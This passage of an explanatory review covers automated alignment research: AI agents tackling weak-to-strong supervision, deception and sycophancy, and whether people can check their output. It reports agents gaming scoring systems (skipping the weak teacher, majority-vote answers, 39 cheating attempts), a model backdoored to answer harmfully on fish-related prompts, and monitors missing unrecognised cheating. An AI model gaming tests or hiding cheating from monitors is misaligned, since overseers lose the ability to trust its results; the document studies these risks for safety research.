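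Another critic thought neither side had enough time or information. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. This objection seems right, and it limits what the 77% shows about expert judgment in general. A panel that spent a day on each proposal might agree more or find more to disagree about.

An informal trial gives another reason to be cautious about quick reviews. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a real selection round for the fellowship without telling the people who ranked them. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. The team had picked these two from 40, so they don't represent the AI's typical output.

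### Predicting the next experiment

A small study from July 2026 tested whether models can anticipate what safety researchers do next. It reduced each of four recent alignment papers to its main finding. Seven models then proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments for each paper, and an LLM judge checked whether any matched the experiments in the original.

The results depended more on the paper than on the AI model. Together, the AI models found all eight missing experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. The harder paper was about a model trained on a mix of normal recipes and poisonous fish recipes. That model behaved well in ordinary tests but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. The paper went on to study a particular training technique that none of the AI models connected with this finding.

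The study first reported that two of the weaker models had memorized one of the papers, because they said they recognized it. A reader pointed out that one of these models came out before the paper. The study's author agreed that the training dates were wrong and suggested that the models had falsely claimed to recognize the paper. In a new check, none of the seven models could name any of the paper's authors. The reader didn't think the mistake undermined the main results and was more concerned about the small number of papers and whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability.

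A larger problem for judging proposals is that the study counts any proposed experiment the researchers didn't run as a miss. Some of these proposals looked reasonable, such as swapping the recipes so that only the fish dishes were safe. Nobody ran them, so the study can't show whether they were worse than the experiments the researchers chose. It measures how well models predict researchers' choices.

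### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has also had AI agents carry out their own alignment ideas, on problems with measurable results. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The score was

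performance gap recovered = (trained model − weak teacher) / (best possible − weak teacher)

The score is 0 if the strong model only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it could have with correct answers to learn from. Two human researchers spent seven days improving methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, using about 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

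The best method transferred unevenly to problems the agents hadn't worked on, scoring 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, it found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so it doesn't rule out better results from other ideas.

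A second study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used a wider range of tests. Teams of five agents worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each problem, the agents trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and tried to improve its scores on three to five tests. A method's overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed on each test. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 1% of the gaps would score only 20%, compared with an ordinary average of about 60%, so the agents couldn't score well while neglecting a test.

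The agents' methods improved performance on all ten problems and on tests the agents had never seen. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly made the models behave better in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. On seven of the problems, 28 safety researchers wrote a total of 30 ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents' method closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for the best human idea.

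The comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from about 150 attempts and report the best, while the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. It's still good evidence that running many trials that take few resources can make up for poor initial judgment. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

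Chen and colleagues then tried using novelty to filter ideas. In two extra runs, an agent could test a method only if an LLM judge rated it surprising enough. The winning methods were more novel, and they scored at least as well as the originals on the tests the agents were trying to improve. In the simulated conversations, however, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the original, while the one for sycophancy was worse and barely improved on the untrained model. One run per problem isn't enough to tell whether the filter helps.

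Results depended on the choice of tests. When a team worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) with only one test, its method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same problem, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made performance worse on the other. A jailbreak test had a similar weakness, since a model could score well by refusing harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

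Even several tests can miss a side effect. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their test of instruction following had only 200 questions, so a score had to fall by about 11 to 13 percentage points to count as clear damage. All ten winning methods passed, although all of them lowered scores on this test, five by 9.5 to 12 points.

### Can people check the work?

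The agents' success on measurable problems has not settled whether people could safely rely on them for the rest of alignment research. Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about much of it in a 2025 essay that helped inspire the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine. Carlsmith considers most empirical alignment research similar to ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Companies also have a strong incentive to solve the same checking problems in other fields, such as biology. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, which deals with questions that experiments and formal proofs can do little to answer.

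Critics argue that even ordinary experiments depend on conceptual judgment. One critic cited two measurements of how long a brain chemical takes to be reabsorbed that differed about tenfold. Repeating the experiments would confirm both numbers. They differed because one experiment had actually measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this explanation, an experiment can probably test it. The critic answered that researchers can check a flaw that an AI points out, but they can't easily check its assurance that nothing is missing.

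Bowkis and colleagues think that convincing but wrong work could pass review even if no AI system is attempting sabotage. If people train agents to produce work that reviewers approve, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent testing a model for hidden goals could give a file a name that reveals the test to the model.

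They also worry about how researchers combine evidence. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a hidden goal or not, and ten studies each double the odds that it doesn't. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of a hidden goal falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong, that the studies reveal nothing if it is wrong, and that their results don't change how likely it is to be wrong. The chance of a hidden goal is then about 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or roughly 10%. Researchers who treated these studies as independent would be far too confident, even if every study was competent.

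The automated research so far supports the optimists where independent tests exist. Anthropic caught agents exploiting its scoring system, for instance by skipping the weak teacher and choosing the most common answer to each math problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which produced a winning method. But the checks would have missed any cheating the monitor didn't recognize, and the agents weren't trying hard to hide their cheating.

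Reviewers also seem to judge completed experiments more consistently than proposals, as they did when scoring effectiveness in the human execution study. TASTE therefore doesn't show that experts would be equally unreliable at checking finished alignment research.

For questions with no test to check the answers, the pessimists have the stronger argument, though it's mostly theoretical. Experts have missed copied ideas, and LLM judges often approve unsound plans. No study described here has shown that a large body of automated alignment research reached a wrong conclusion that experts approved. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a direct test, in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them with AI assistance. The share of errors the second team misses would be much better evidence than either side has now.

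### Removing duplicates and running small trials

The evidence suggests a limited use for novelty when trials are cheap. Imagine a laboratory that wants to make a model less sycophantic and has 200 AI-written proposals for training methods:

1. An LLM groups proposals that would lead to essentially the same experiment. Researchers keep the clearest one from each group, which leaves 60. Methods that are already in the literature stay in as baselines, and researchers keep both proposals when they can't tell whether two are the same.
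2. The laboratory tries all 60 on a small model for 30 minutes each, using several tests of sycophancy and checks for side effects. This takes 30 GPU-hours, compared with 100 for all 200 proposals.
3. It repeats the ten most promising methods three times each, which takes another 15 GPU-hours. Fixing the number of repeats in advance prevents an agent from rerunning a method until it gets lucky.
4. It tests the best three on new questions, in long conversations and on a larger model. Researchers inspect the code and the model's answers before choosing one.

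If the laboratory keeps doubtful cases, a mistake in the first step usually wastes only half a GPU-hour on an unnecessary trial. Ranking the 60 proposals by novelty would be riskier. If novelty ratings had a correlation of 0.1 with final results, the top-rated proposal would be about 0.23 standard deviations better than average. If short trials had a correlation of 0.5, the proposal that did best in them would be about 1.16 standard deviations better than average. Both correlations are assumed, but a laboratory could measure its own by running a random sample of the 60 proposals in full.

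This process is less reliable when the small trials don't resemble the intended use. A method might work on a small model but not on a commercial one, as happened with the best weak-to-strong method. Larger trials would help, but each costs more, so the laboratory could run fewer of them and would have less evidence for choosing among proposals. It would also need people to decide which side effects to test for.

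The process fails in a more basic way if the question is whether a particular model is deceptive. Researchers can train some models to deceive, remove duplicate proposals for detecting deception, and try the rest on those models. Suppose the best detector catches 95% of the deceptive models and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The laboratory then runs it on a new model that it thinks has a 10% chance of being deceptive, and the detector does not flag it.

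If the detector works equally well on deception that nobody planted, the chance that the new model is deceptive falls to about 0.6%, but if it catches only 20% of such cases, the chance is still about 8%. The laboratory can't find out which figure is right by running more trials on the deliberately trained models, because those trials only measure how well the detector finds planted deception. Researchers would have to judge how closely planted deception resembles unplanted deception, and which proposal is most likely to produce a more realistic test. On proposals like these, the TASTE researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before filtering.
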